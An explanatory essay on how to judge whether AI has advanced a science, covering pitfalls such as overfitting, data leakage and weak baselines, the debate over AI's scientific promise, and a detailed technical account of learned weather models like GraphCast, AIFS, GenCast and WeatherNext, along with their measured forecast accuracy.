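# Which sciences AI has advanced, and why weather forecasting and protein structure led the way

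## What would show that AI has advanced a science?

Artificial intelligence (AI) in science dates back to at least the 1960s, when a team at Stanford University began work on DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structures of molecules from chemical measurements by applying rules that chemists had supplied. A successor, Meta-DENDRAL, worked out such rules from examples, which made it one of the first important cases of machine learning, as King recounts in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026). In machine learning, a program's behaviour comes from examples rather than written instructions. Nearly everything that people now call AI in science uses it.

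Researchers have tried AI in almost every field, with very uneven results. Weather forecasting and protein structure prediction have changed most. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts now runs AI models in its regular service, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, earned two of its makers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Many other fields have produced a great many papers about AI but much less progress. Judging which fields AI has advanced requires a standard for what counts as an advance, and some understanding of how these programs can seem to work when they do not.

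### How a learned model works, and how it can mislead

A physics-based model uses equations to compute what a system will do. A weather model, for example, starts with the current pressure, temperature and motion of the air, uses the laws of physics to calculate their values a few minutes later, and repeats this step until it reaches the day being forecast. A learned model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and doesn't need those equations. Training sets the parameters by comparing the formula's output with examples whose answers are known.

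Suppose someone wants to predict tomorrow's noon temperature from today's, with the formula

tomorrow = *a* + *b* × today.

The examples are four past days. Two were 10 °C, and the days after them were 13 °C and 11 °C. The other two were 20 °C, and the days after them were 17 °C and 19 °C. Training begins with a guess, such as *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, which predicts that tomorrow will be the same as today. That guess misses by 3, 1, 3 and 1 degrees, so the average squared error is 5. The training program then repeatedly adjusts *a* and *b* slightly to lower this average, until no adjustment helps. It ends at *a* = 6 and *b* = 0.6. The formula now predicts 12 °C after a 10-degree day and 18 °C after a 20-degree day. It misses by one degree each time, so the average squared error is 1. The program learned from the examples alone that milder days tend to follow unusually hot or cold ones, and the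 formula represents this pattern by setting *b* to 0.6.

The models in the news work on the same principle, but they have millions or billions of parameters, while this one has two. Their formulas are neural networks, which are long chains of simple calculations where the results of each layer feed into the next.

The opening guess, "same as today", also serves as a baseline, an existing method against which to compare a new one. A model that cannot beat it is useless, but beating it proves little because no forecaster relies on it. A new model should be compared with the best method already in use, though a researcher who wants a flattering result can always find a weaker baseline.

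A low error on the training examples proves even less. If the formula has one parameter for each of the four days, it can reproduce all four answers exactly and still fail to predict day five. This is called overfitting. The model has fitted chance features of its examples along with, or instead of, the pattern that will recur. Real cases are subtler. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (Channing and Ghosh, 2025) describes a rainfall model that scores very well because it has learned the seasonal cycle in its training data, but fails once the climate shifts.

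The usual defence is to hold some examples back and test on those. It fails if information from the test cases has reached the model, a fault known as data leakage. Suppose the temperature archive stores a three-day average centred on each day, instead of the day's own reading, to smooth out noise. Today's entry then contains part of tomorrow's temperature. A model could do very well on past years, including years held back from training, and still fail at real forecasts, because tomorrow's reading would not exist yet. A cruder form of leakage is to train on the test cases themselves. Princeton University's *Response to ASAP Request for Information* (2025), a letter to the offices of two US senators from the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, likens this to teaching to the test.

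Researchers can easily cause leakage by accident, and it is hard for readers to spot. The best protection is a blind test, which uses cases whose answers the entrants cannot have seen. Weather forecasts can be tested this way every day. CASP, a contest for predicting protein structures, has run a blind test every two years since 1994.

### Three uses of AI

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, called AI a "suitcase word", meaning a word that holds many meanings, and Manyika (2026) remarks in *Introductory Notes* that it has gained more since. The term has at least three different uses, and what would count as success differs between them.

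The oldest kind is the predictor trained on one field's own measurements, such as AlphaFold or the learned weather models. People choose the problem, the data and the measure of success, and the model produces the answers. For this reason King, who builds robotic laboratories, insists that prediction alone is not scientific autonomy. That seems right, but the narrowness makes the result easier to judge, because there is a question, an answer and a score.

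More recently, scientists have begun using AI assistants for routine work such as literature searches, data cleaning, programming and grant proposals. Most of these assistants are built on large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which learn from huge quantities of text. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes such tasks taking minutes instead of hours or days, but there is little evidence that this makes scientists more productive. The computer scientist Yolanda Gil, in a news story that The Lowdown Blog reposted as *Science PhD's Double Outperformance of AI But Embrace It For Research* (2026), calls the studies "limited" but says scientists would riot if anyone took the tools away. Saving time is welcome, but a field could save many hours without learning anything new.

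General-purpose models can also produce results themselves, such as a hypothesis, an algorithm or a proof. Google DeepMind describes how Gary Peltz, a Stanford researcher, looked for existing drugs that might treat scarring of the liver. Peltz picked two candidates based on long experience and a reading of the literature. Co-Scientist, a system in which several copies of a language model propose and criticise ideas, picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. Five drugs make a very small sample, and the story comes from the company that built the system. Still, the drugs were tested in an experiment, and this use of AI calls for that kind of evidence because a fluent hypothesis is worth little until someone tests it.

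The uses do overlap. A general-purpose model can call on AlphaFold as a tool, much as a biologist does.

### Three tests of an advance

A strong claim that AI has advanced a science should pass three tests. The AI method has to beat the best older method, it has to do so on unseen cases with someone other than its makers judging the results, and working scientists have to rely on it.

A new method can beat an older one on a single score without being more useful. *A new golden age of discovery* (Griffin, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Google DeepMind's own weather research. A forecast that places a storm slightly off its true position loses marks twice, once for rain that did not fall and once for rain it missed. A forecast of light drizzle over the whole region loses fewer marks but is less useful. The team began with a few variables, such as surface temperature, and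 later moved to more than 1,300 measures inspired by the European Centre's scorecard. A comparison is stronger evidence of progress when the field had agreed on the measure before the new method appeared.

Outside judging deals with leakage, and with the ordinary human tendency to stop looking for mistakes once the result is good.

Reliance is the hardest of the three to measure. Manyika, a senior executive at Google, reports that more than 3.3 million scientists in over 190 countries have used AlphaFold's predicted structures. That is a large number for a specialist tool, but scientists can look up a structure without relying on it. Better evidence, where it exists, comes from a weather service that issues warnings based on a model, or a laboratory that lets a prediction decide which experiment to run, because both have something to lose if the answer is wrong. Blind tests and evidence of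 use are both needed, since a popular model that hasn't been blind tested might only be fashionable, and one that wins blind tests but gains no users may be good at something the field does not need.

The same scheme works for mathematics with some adjustment. What mathematicians had managed by themselves takes the place of the older method, an open problem has no known answer that could leak, and a computer can often check the proof. When an answer exists, organisers can keep it secret. In the First Proof challenge of February 2026, mathematicians set ten unpublished research problems, and Google DeepMind's Aletheia solved six within the week allowed, the best result of any entrant.

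Some critics would call all this too lenient. Channing and Ghosh define scientific discovery as new explanatory understanding, so they would count a model that forecasts correctly but explains nothing as only a technical achievement. They point to an experiment in which a neural network learned to predict the paths of planets with high accuracy, but the forces implied by its predictions looked nothing like Newton's. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point in their essay *Could AI slow science?* (2025), using the example of astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe. These astronomers predicted the planets' motions very well, adding small circles called epicycles to the orbits whenever a discrepancy appeared, but greater accuracy would never have led them to the Sun-centred system.

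The objection has merit, because Earth-centred astronomy would have passed all three tests. It made good predictions, which were checked against the sky, and astronomers relied on it for centuries. So the tests show that a science can do something it could not do before, but not that scientists understand more. How much this matters depends on the field. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that the practical outcome may be the whole aim in weather forecasting or in making new materials, whereas the aim in pure mathematics is human understanding. Most sciences have both aims to some degree.

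### Why the number of papers is poor evidence

Papers are much easier to count than advances. Stanford HAI found about 80,150 AI-related publications in the natural sciences in 2025, up 26% from 63,547 the year before. They made up 6.8% of all natural-science publications. Earth science had the highest share, at 8.8%, and the physical sciences had the lowest, at 5.8%. All these shares were below 1% in 2010.

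Such a count includes any paper that mentions AI, whether the method worked, failed, or beat only a weak baseline. Early in the pandemic, for example, more than 400 papers addressed diagnosing COVID-19 with AI, but none yielded a clinically useful tool, according to Kapoor and Narayanan's letter. The categories are also too broad for a rise in the total to show which field gained. "Physical sciences" in the index combines meteorology, where learned models have transformed forecasting, with polymer science and mineral processing.

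Career incentives also push the numbers up. The same letter cites research in which scientists who adopted AI published 67% more papers than their peers, received three times the citations and became team leaders four years earlier. These are associations, as Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* notes, and ambitious people may take up new tools sooner. Either way, a scientist has good reason to use AI in a paper even if it doesn't help answer the question.

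Paper counts were a poor measure of progress even before AI arrived. Narayanan and Kapoor report that yearly output grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while every available measure of actual progress stayed flat or declined. Those measures have flaws too. One of them counts a paper as disruptive if later authors cite it without also citing the work it built on. AlphaFold is not disruptive by that measure, which is a reason to be cautious about the claim that science is slowing. The paper counts do support Stanford HAI's own, more modest claim that AI methods are becoming a routine part of scientific practice.

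### Two expectations

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and shared the Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, expects AI to become a general method of science. A typical protein could in principle take some 10^300 shapes, far too many to try one by one, but AlphaFold finds roughly the right one in seconds because it has learned which shapes are plausible. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024), Hassabis called this way of searching "a very general solution" and conjectured that a learning algorithm on an ordinary computer can efficiently discover and model any pattern found in nature. Hassabis and Manyika (2026) explain why in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*. Most things in nature, from a cell's behaviour to a planet's orbit, have a stable structure that has survived over time, and that structure should give a neural network something to learn. Hassabis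 qualifies the strongest version of the claim with a "maybe". Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, is bolder and estimates that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of biology and medicine into five to ten. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) quotes his forecast with some reserve.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the gains to depend on context, and think AI may slow progress in many fields. Scientists can read only so many papers, so when many more are published, attention shifts towards work that is already famous. Few scientists are trained in software engineering and reviewers seldom look at code, so errors last for years; Narayanan and Kapoor have collected flawed uses of machine learning in more than 600 papers. Good predictions can also prolong belief in a bad theory. They add that these problems may not occur in every field, and that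 better institutions could change the outcome. One reader objected in a comment that the essay considers AI much like the language models of July 2025, while the industry's leaders are forecasting systems that do not exist yet. That is a fair objection to the essay as a reply to Amodei, but it matters less to the argument about attention and incentives, which would apply even more strongly to an AI that was better at writing papers.

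Hassabis and the much more cautious Channing and Ghosh list nearly the same conditions for AI to be useful in a science. Hassabis looks for problems with an enormous number of possible answers, a clear objective, and either plenty of data or a good simulator. Channing and Ghosh list systematically generated data, clear measures of success, well-understood uncertainty, repeatable experiments and simulations. They disagree with Hassabis about how many sciences meet these conditions, or could be made to meet them at a reasonable cost. Hassabis thinks "a lot of problems" already do. Channing and Ghosh reply that sciences that don't meet them often need heavy investment in data and organisation before AI is useful. If Hassabis is right, successes should spread to fields that began with poor data, as simulators and stronger models make up for the shortage. If Channing and Ghosh are right, successes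 should stay concentrated in fields that already had decades of shared measurement and open testing, and AI should mostly increase the number of papers in other fields.

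## How does a learned model forecast the weather?

Weather services had measured the atmosphere, shared their readings and checked their forecasts for decades before anyone trained a neural network on the results. Their standard method is to estimate the current state of the atmosphere and then compute what it will do next. Learned models perform the second step, but nearly all still depend on a physics-based system for the first.

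### Forecasting with equations

Numerical weather prediction, the physics-based method, begins with observations from satellites, aircraft, ships, buoys and ground stations. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) uses around 60 million of them to set the starting conditions for a forecast, according to its announcement of its own learned model (ECMWF, 2025).

Even 60 million readings leave gaps, because there are few instruments in the middle of the Pacific, and satellites measure radiation, from which forecasters have to infer temperature and humidity. Forecasters fill the gaps by combining the readings with a short forecast made a few hours earlier, a process called data assimilation.

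The calculation is easy for a single place. Suppose the earlier forecast gives 10 °C for this moment, with a typical error of 2 degrees, and a thermometer reads 13 °C, with a typical error of 1 degree. If the two errors are independent, the best estimate is an average that weights each value by one over the square of its typical error. The thermometer reading therefore gets four times the weight of the forecast, and the estimate is (10 + 4 × 13) / 5 = 12.4 °C.

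ECMWF does something similar for the whole atmosphere at once, using a method called 4D-Var. *From observations to forecasts* (ECMWF, 2026) outlines the method, whose fourth dimension is time. 4D-Var searches for a starting state that does not differ too much from the earlier forecast and from which the physics-based model, run forward over several hours, comes close to all the observations in that period. The result, called the analysis, is the best available estimate of the atmosphere at one moment.

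The model then moves the analysis forward in short steps. ECMWF's Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) does this for boxes of air about 9 km across.

Many processes that affect the weather are smaller than a box. A shower cloud may be 2 km wide, and the eddies that carry heat up from warm ground are smaller still. The model can't compute them individually, so it estimates their combined effect from the average conditions in the box. For example, when the air near the ground is warm and moist enough to rise, the model uses a rule to estimate how much of it rises, how much rain falls and how much the air above warms. Scientists tune these approximations against measurements, but the approximations remain one of the main sources of error.

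The other main source of error is the analysis, because small mistakes in the starting state grow quickly. ECMWF therefore also runs an ensemble of 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states. If 40 of them predict a storm on the coast, the chance of one is roughly 80%.

Physics-based forecasts improve when scientists refine the approximations or buy a faster computer. But Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) point out in *GraphCast* that the forecasts do not improve just because the archive of past weather grows. Learned models were a way to use that archive.

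### ERA5, the training data

A learned model can train on a series of past analyses, in which each one shows the weather and the next shows what followed. A reanalysis produces such a series by running one fixed system over all the old observations. The original analyses are less consistent because ECMWF has upgraded its system many times, and each upgrade shifted them a little.

Most learned models use ECMWF's ERA5 reanalysis. It starts in 1940 and gives the state of the atmosphere every hour, on a grid with points about 31 km apart and 137 levels from the ground up. ECMWF adds each new day after a five-day delay. According to ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026), a successor with a 14 km grid should begin to appear in late 2027.

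ERA5 combines measurements with the output of a physics-based model. Where there were no instruments, its values come mostly from the model. A network trained on ERA5 therefore learns partly from that model's physics and also picks up its errors. ERA5's rainfall values are known to be less reliable, so Lam and colleagues left rainfall out of their main tests.

Like the smoothed temperature archive described earlier, ERA5 can leak future information into a test. Its states for midnight and noon, Universal Time, draw on observations from up to nine hours later, so a forecast that starts from one of them already uses data from the period it is meant to predict. Lam and colleagues therefore started their test forecasts only at 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., when ERA5 uses observations from up to three hours later, the same as the ECMWF forecasts they were competing with. Their model's scores visibly improved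 when they started at midnight and noon instead.

### GraphCast, step by step

Google DeepMind published GraphCast in *Science* in 2023. Newer models have overtaken it, and ECMWF stopped running its experimental copy in May 2026. GraphCast is still the easiest model to use to explain the method, because most later models kept its basic structure.

Its version of ERA5 has a point every quarter of a degree, which makes 721 rows from pole to pole and 1,440 columns around the globe, or 1,038,240 points. Each point has five variables at the surface (air temperature, two components of wind, pressure and rainfall) and six at each of 37 levels higher up (temperature, humidity, three components of wind, and the height of the level). That makes 5 + 6 × 37 = 227 numbers per point, so one state of the world's weather is 1,038,240 × 227 = 235,680,480 numbers.

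GraphCast takes in two of these states, the current one and one from six hours earlier. No single state fully describes the atmosphere, and the earlier one supplies some of what is missing. Lam and colleagues found that two states worked better than one, but a third added too little to justify the extra memory. The model also receives information known in advance, such as the time of day, the season, the incoming sunlight, the height of the ground, and which points are land.

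The calculation then has three stages.

GraphCast's encoder moves the data from a latitude-longitude grid onto a mesh with nearly even spacing. Lines of longitude converge at the poles, so the original grid has many more points there than necessary. To build the mesh, its designers started with an icosahedron, a solid with 12 corners and 20 triangular faces. They split each triangle into four, pushed the new corners out onto the sphere, and did this six times. The finished mesh has 40,962 points, about one for every 25 on the original grid. For each mesh point, the encoder condenses the nearby values into a list of 512 numbers. Training determines what these numbers represent.

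The processor does the forecasting in 16 rounds. In each round, every mesh point receives messages from the points linked to it and uses them to update its own list of numbers. Each message is a set of numbers that a small neural network computes from the lists at both ends of the link. Within a round, the same network computes the messages for every link on Earth, so what it learns from storms in the Atlantic also applies in the Pacific. The mesh keeps the links from every stage of its construction. The shortest join neighbours a little over 100 km apart, and the longest, from the original icosahedron, span about 7,000 km. With the short links alone, information would travel only about 2,000 km in 16 rounds.

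The decoder maps the results back to the original grid. Each grid point lies inside one triangle of the mesh, and the decoder uses the lists at that triangle's three corners to compute how much each of the 227 variables will change in six hours. Adding the changes to the present state gives the forecast. If the temperature is 12 °C and the decoder's output is −3, the forecast is 9 °C.

To predict further ahead, the program feeds its forecast back in as though it were the present state. Forty rounds make a ten-day forecast.

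Training lowers the average squared error through small adjustments to the model's parameters, as with the two-parameter temperature formula in the previous section. Each six-hour forecast is compared with ERA5's state for that time. GraphCast's training began with 300,000 adjustments on single-step forecasts. But a model that is accurate over one step can still go wrong over forty, because from the second step onwards it uses its own slightly faulty output as input. Training therefore continued with 11,000 adjustments on longer forecasts, which grew from two steps to twelve, or three days.

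People make many choices about how a model is trained, including how much each altitude counts toward the average error. GraphCast's training gave more weight to the lower atmosphere, where most of the air is, than to the stratosphere. Relative to ECMWF's forecast, GraphCast did worst at the high levels that counted least in training.

Lam and colleagues also kept the test fair by following the standard practice of holding back the test data. They developed the model on data from the years up to 2017, and did not look at later data or train on it until the design was final.

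### AIFS, the version in daily use

ECMWF's learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), entered regular service alongside the IFS in February 2025, and version 2 replaced the first in May 2026. AIFS takes two states of the atmosphere, predicts the state six hours ahead, and uses that prediction as input for the next step. In *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025) describe a model with input and output on a 31 km grid and a 16-layer processor that works on a coarser grid of 40,320 points. The processor is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. For each point, it computes how much weight to give to information from other points within a window along the same band of latitude. Version 2 of the single-forecast model kept this core design and added ocean waves and snow cover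 to the output.

Training has two phases. The model first learns to forecast a single step, using ERA5 data from 1979 to 2022. It then learns to forecast up to three days ahead, using ECMWF's operational analyses, which the centre produces for its daily forecasts. The second phase matters because ERA5 arrives five days late, so a real forecast has to start from an operational analysis, which differs slightly from ERA5.

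Even a slight change in starting conditions can make a learned model's forecasts worse, as became clear in 2026 when an upgrade to the IFS changed the character of its analyses. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that when ECMWF tested the unchanged first version of AIFS on the new analyses, errors in surface air temperature rose by up to 20%. The team retrained the model partly on trial data from the upgraded system, which removed nearly all of the added error. Changed inputs can also degrade a physics-based model's forecasts, but AIFS has no physical equations to constrain it and relies entirely on patterns in the analyses it learned from.

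Because a learned model doesn't solve physical equations, it can forecast impossible values. Early AIFS forecasts sometimes had negative rainfall, or more rain from convection (rising warm air) than total rain, even though convective rain is part of the total. Moldovan and colleagues fixed both problems by changing the network's last layer, which now turns negative amounts into zero and computes convective rain as a fraction between 0 and 1 of the total. The change also largely stopped the model from forecasting too much drizzle, perhaps because the network could now use any negative number to mean "no rain" instead of having to hit zero exactly. The fixes don't force the model to obey physics in general, such as by conserving mass or energy.

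### Why squared error blurs a forecast

GraphCast and the single-forecast version of AIFS share a defect: they are trained to minimize squared error, which favors blurred forecasts when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose a storm will drop 20 mm of rain on one of two towns, with equal chances for each. A forecaster who picks one town will be exactly right half the time. Otherwise the forecast will be wrong by 20 mm in both towns, for a total squared error of 400 + 400 = 800, so the average is 400. A forecast of 10 mm for both towns is always wrong by 10 mm in each, for a total of only 200.

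Squared error is always lowest, on average, for the mean of the possible outcomes. A network trained on it will therefore smear out a storm whose position is uncertain, even though the result describes something that cannot happen. The smearing grows with the length of the forecast because the uncertainty does. A physics-based model doesn't have this tendency and predicts a sharp storm, possibly in the wrong place. A misplaced storm is penalized twice, once where the storm was predicted and once where it occurred, so the forecast can score worse than a smeared one. Google DeepMind's researchers noticed this double penalty in their early rainfall scores.

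Blurring explains little of GraphCast's lead over ECMWF's forecast. Lam and colleagues blurred each forecast by whatever amount most improved its scores, and GraphCast still did better on 88% of the measures, compared with 90% before the blurring.

Blurring makes forecasts less useful for some purposes, though. If a cyclone in the northern hemisphere passes north of a town, the town gets a west wind, and if it passes to the south, an east wind. A strong west wind and an equally strong east wind average to no wind. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) found that GraphCast's wind speeds were far too low for this reason. Running a blurry model 50 times from different starts isn't enough to fix the problem. When *GenCast* tested this with GraphCast, the forecasts were too much alike, which made the ensemble overconfident.

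### A score for ensembles

What forecasters want is a set of sharp forecasts that differ as much as the real possibilities do. To train a model for that, they need a score that rewards it. The usual one is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = E|*X* − *y*| − ½ E|*X* − *X*′|

Here *y* is what happened, *X* and *X*′ are two forecasts picked independently at random from the ensemble, and E means the average over all picks. The first term is the average error, and the second lowers the score as the forecasts differ more from one another. Lower scores are better.

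If the outcome was 10 and the ensemble was {0, 10}, the errors are 10 and 0, so the first term is their average, 5. The four possible pairs (0 and 0, 0 and 10, 10 and 0, 10 and 10) have differences of 0, 10, 10 and 0. These average 5, and half of that is 2.5, so the score is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. A single forecast of 5 has an error of 5 and no spread, so it scores 5.

Each forecast would have received the same score if the outcome had been 0. If 0 and 10 are equally likely, the ensemble {0, 10} therefore averages 2.5 and the compromise averages 5. A single forecast of 10 scores either 0 or 10, which also averages 5, so blurring no longer improves the score. Adding unnecessary spread doesn't improve it either: if the outcome is certain to be 10, the ensemble {10, 10} scores 0 and {0, 10} still scores 2.5. On average, no ensemble does better than one that matches the true probabilities.

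Running a large ensemble at every training adjustment would be slow, so developers typically run just two forecasts. With only two, half of the pairs in the score's second term match a forecast with itself, which understates the spread. A model trained on this score would produce forecasts that are too similar. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) corrects this with a "fair" version of the score that leaves out the self-pairs. For forecasts of 0 and 10 and an outcome of 10, the fair score is 5 − 5 = 0.

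The fair score is right on average, even though a score of 0 looks too generous when one of the two forecasts was badly wrong. Suppose the observed value is 10 and a model forecasts either 0 or 10 with equal chances. A quarter of the time, both forecasts are 0 and the fair score is 10. The rest of the time, at least one forecast is 10 and the fair score is 0. The average is 2.5, exactly what the full formula gives for the model's true spread. The uncorrected score would average 3.75.

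### How the newer models make ensembles

GenCast, which Google DeepMind introduced in late 2023, is a diffusion model, like many image generators, and doesn't use CRPS in training. Instead, the program adds random noise to real weather states, and the network learns to remove it, given the two preceding states. To forecast, GenCast starts from pure noise and removes it over a series of passes until a plausible change in the weather remains. It adds that change to the present state to get the weather 12 hours later, then repeats the process with fresh noise. Thirty of these steps produce a 15-day forecast. Different noise leads to a different but equally sharp forecast.

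Price and colleagues show GenCast's forecasts of Typhoon Hagibis, which struck Japan in October 2019. The individual forecasts were sharp even 15 days ahead, but their average was blurry and looked much like GraphCast's single forecast. A week before landfall, the storm's predicted tracks spread widely, but by the last day they had converged.

Diffusion takes many passes through the network for each forecast step, but the ensemble version of AIFS, AIFS ENS, needs only one. It adds random noise inside the processor and learns from two forecasts at a time, scored with a measure based on CRPS. Lang and Magnusson (2025), in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, report that this approach was also more accurate than diffusion in ECMWF's tests. The system produces 51 forecasts four times a day, each covering 15 days (ECMWF, *AIFS ENS v2*).

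The 50 main forecasts also start from slightly different analyses, which ECMWF prepares for its physics-based ensemble. In the first version, the resulting spread was too wide for many variables. Lang and Magnusson think this was probably because ECMWF had sized those differences for a physics-based model with larger errors.

Google DeepMind also moved to CRPS. Its WeatherNext 2 uses the method of Alet and colleagues, who separate two kinds of uncertainty. The first arises because a finite archive doesn't contain enough information to determine the best model. To represent it, they train four networks from different random starting points and take a quarter of the ensemble from each. The second arises because the description of the present state leaves out details that affect later weather. To represent it, they draw 32 random numbers at every step of each forecast and use them to alter the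 whole network slightly.

The small number of random inputs matters because CRPS judges each place separately. In the example of the two towns, an ensemble could get a perfect score for both by giving each town rain in half of its forecasts, even if some forecasts had two storms and others had none. But the same 32 numbers affect the entire globe at once, so changing them tends to shift a storm as a whole. Alet and colleagues found that the weather on each map was mostly consistent from place to place, though training never checked for this.

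Individual forecasts are not perfectly consistent across space and time. WeatherNext 3, released in September 2026, uses the same approach with two networks instead of four, and compensates by switching off random parts of each network. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) report in *WeatherNext 3* that its rainfall maps contain faint hexagons, left by the model's internal mesh. In the output that predicts readings at weather stations, a single forecast can be too warm or too cold over the whole world, then jump to a different error six hours later, when the model draws new random numbers. These faults affect the median of all 64 forecasts, and probabilities calculated from them, much less, though the hexagons still show in the average. They matter more to someone who needs one realistic hour-by-hour sequence of weather. ECMWF has addressed the same weakness in version 2 of AIFS ENS with a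 score that compares maps at several spatial scales.

### Time and energy

A finished network needs very little computing to make a forecast:

| System | Forecast | Grid | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFS (physics-based) | 10 days | about 9 km | about an hour on 11,664 processor cores | Lam and colleagues |
| GraphCast | 10 days | about 28 km | under 1 minute on one chip | Lam and colleagues |
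| AIFS, single forecast (version 1.1) | 10 days | about 31 km | 2.5 minutes on one chip | Moldovan and colleagues |
| GenCast, one ensemble member | 15 days | about 28 km | 8 minutes on one chip | Price and colleagues |
| WeatherNext 2 method, one member | 15 days | about 28 km | just under 1 minute on one chip | Alet and colleagues |

The chips differ in type, so small differences between the learned models mean little, but the gap between all of them and the IFS is large enough to matter. ECMWF (2025) puts the energy saving from AIFS ENS at a factor of about 1,000.

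Part of that saving comes from AIFS doing less work than the IFS. The IFS's 9 km grid has about 12 times as many points across the globe as AIFS's 31 km grid, and the IFS computes many things that AIFS leaves out. Each AIFS forecast also needs an analysis, which the physics-based system has to produce first. But the coarser grid accounts for only a factor of about 12 in the 1,000-fold saving. Most of the rest is a real gain in efficiency, because the network takes one six-hour step where the equations need many short ones.

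### Forecasting straight from observations

The analysis is now the slow part of forecasting. ECMWF's global analyses come every six hours, include observations from up to three hours after their nominal time, and take about three more hours to produce. Rasp and colleagues calculate that the latest available analysis is always between 6 and 12 hours old. Analyses also limit learned models because their errors pass into any model trained on them, and because they make only indirect use of some satellite images.

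WeatherNext 3 relies less on the analysis, though it still cannot start without one. It also takes in hourly images from geostationary satellites, which stay above one spot on the Equator. The newest image is only about an hour old, so the model can produce a fresh forecast every hour. For rain, hourly updates give two to three hours more warning than running the same model every six hours. The model also learns directly from thermometers and humidity sensors at thousands of weather stations, so it can correct some of the analysis's errors near the ground.

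Aardvark Weather, which Anna Vaughan, Stratis Markou and colleagues presented in 2024, was an early attempt to forecast the weather without running any physics-based system. One network turns raw observations into a gridded estimate of the atmosphere, a second steps that estimate forward in time, and a third produces local forecasts. However, Aardvark still learned from ERA5, a dataset made with a physics-based weather model.

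ECMWF's experimental AI-DOP (Direct Observation Prediction) removes that as well. It is a version of AIFS that uses no analysis or reanalysis. It learns from past observations to predict later ones, such as what a satellite instrument or a weather balloon will measure. Before each forecast, it processes the latest 30 hours of observations in five six-hour blocks to build up an internal representation of the atmosphere. One block would not be enough, because many satellites orbit from pole to pole and cover only part of the Earth in six hours.

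In November 2026 ECMWF described a prototype that runs every day on live data, at resolutions of about 100 km and 30 km, and can deliver a forecast within minutes of the last observations. In principle it could do so every half hour. Live data are harder to use than archived data because readings can be late, missing or faulty, and the set of available instruments changes. AI-DOP also uses only some of the observations that 4D-Var does. Rasp and colleagues call the results of such systems promising, but note that most of the global systems either are not yet in regular service or have coarser grids than the physics-based models.

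## How much better are weather forecasts now?

ECMWF's 2025 annual review of its forecast accuracy was the first to cover AIFS in regular service. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that AIFS typically made errors 5 to 15% smaller than the physics-based IFS in the medium range, up to 15 days ahead.

ECMWF compares the single AIFS forecast with a single IFS run, and the AIFS ensemble with the IFS ensemble. For single forecasts, the error is the average gap between the forecast and either the analysis for that moment or readings from weather stations and balloons. For ensembles, ECMWF uses the CRPS. If IFS temperature forecasts are typically off by 2 °C, a 5 to 15% improvement means AIFS forecasts are typically off by 1.7 to 1.9 °C.

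Few people would notice that improvement on any one day, but it is large by the field's standards. In November 2024 ECMWF upgraded the IFS and improved its scores outside the tropics by several percent, the largest gain in its ensemble's upper-air scores from a single upgrade since 2011. AIFS then beat the upgraded IFS by at least as much.

AIFS's forecasts of rain and snow were about 10% better than the IFS's. Haiden and Chevallier also express this as a gain of half a day to a day, meaning that AIFS's forecast for six days ahead is roughly as accurate as the IFS's for five or five and a half. AIFS also predicted the positions of tropical cyclones much more accurately, but its errors in their strength were generally larger because it predicted storms that were too weak.

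AIFS had other weaknesses. Lang and Magnusson found gains of up to 25% in the ensemble's upper-air scores, but worse temperature forecasts near the base of the stratosphere. The first version of the ensemble also produced traces of rain in deserts and, after the first week, occasional false cold spells around the Red Sea. In April 2025, Storm Hans brought up to 446 mm of rain in a day to the southern Alps. Both ensembles warned early of an extreme event but underestimated the peak, AIFS by more.

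Some of these results depend on what the forecasts are scored against. In the first days of a forecast, the AIFS ensemble can look worse than the IFS when ECMWF scores both against its own analyses, but not when it scores them against measurements from weather stations and balloons. This is likely because the analyses share some of the IFS's errors.

### Wind at weather stations

The physics-based ensemble's clearest remaining lead was in forecasting surface wind. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) compared both ECMWF ensembles with readings from 9,246 stations between mid-September and the end of November 2025. AIFS, the AI ensemble, scored about 4% worse on CRPS at every range from one to 15 days.

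Both ensembles scored worse than a baseline that ignores the state of the atmosphere and uses the station's 50 most recent readings as its forecast. A grid point represents a large area, while a station may sit on a ridge or in a sheltered valley, so weather services correct raw forecasts statistically before using them. Kocsis and Baran did this with a short formula that shifts and stretches the ensemble to match local readings, fitted to each station's previous 60 days. Both corrected ensembles then beat the baseline up to day 11. The IFS kept a small lead over the other ensemble, which was statistically significant only in the first four days and at day 15. Kocsis and Baran suspect that the IFS's finer grid explains part of the gap before correction.

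Other evidence on wind is mixed. Lang and Magnusson's station scores also favour the IFS, but ECMWF's technical advisory committee noted in October 2025 that AIFS forecast surface wind better, especially over Europe and over flat country. The result evidently depends on the stations and the season.

The same kind of correction helps learned models generally. Australia's Bureau of Meteorology ran AIFS forecasts through its existing, unmodified correction system, and their accuracy improved about as much as that of ECMWF's physics-based forecasts, according to *Statistical post-processing yields accurate probabilistic forecasts from Artificial Intelligence weather models* (2025). A weather service can therefore adopt a learned model without rebuilding the rest of its system.

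All these scores are for the 2025 versions, before the May 2026 upgrade announced in AlphaGalileo's *Significant update to ECMWF’s key forecasting systems IFS and AIFS* (2026).

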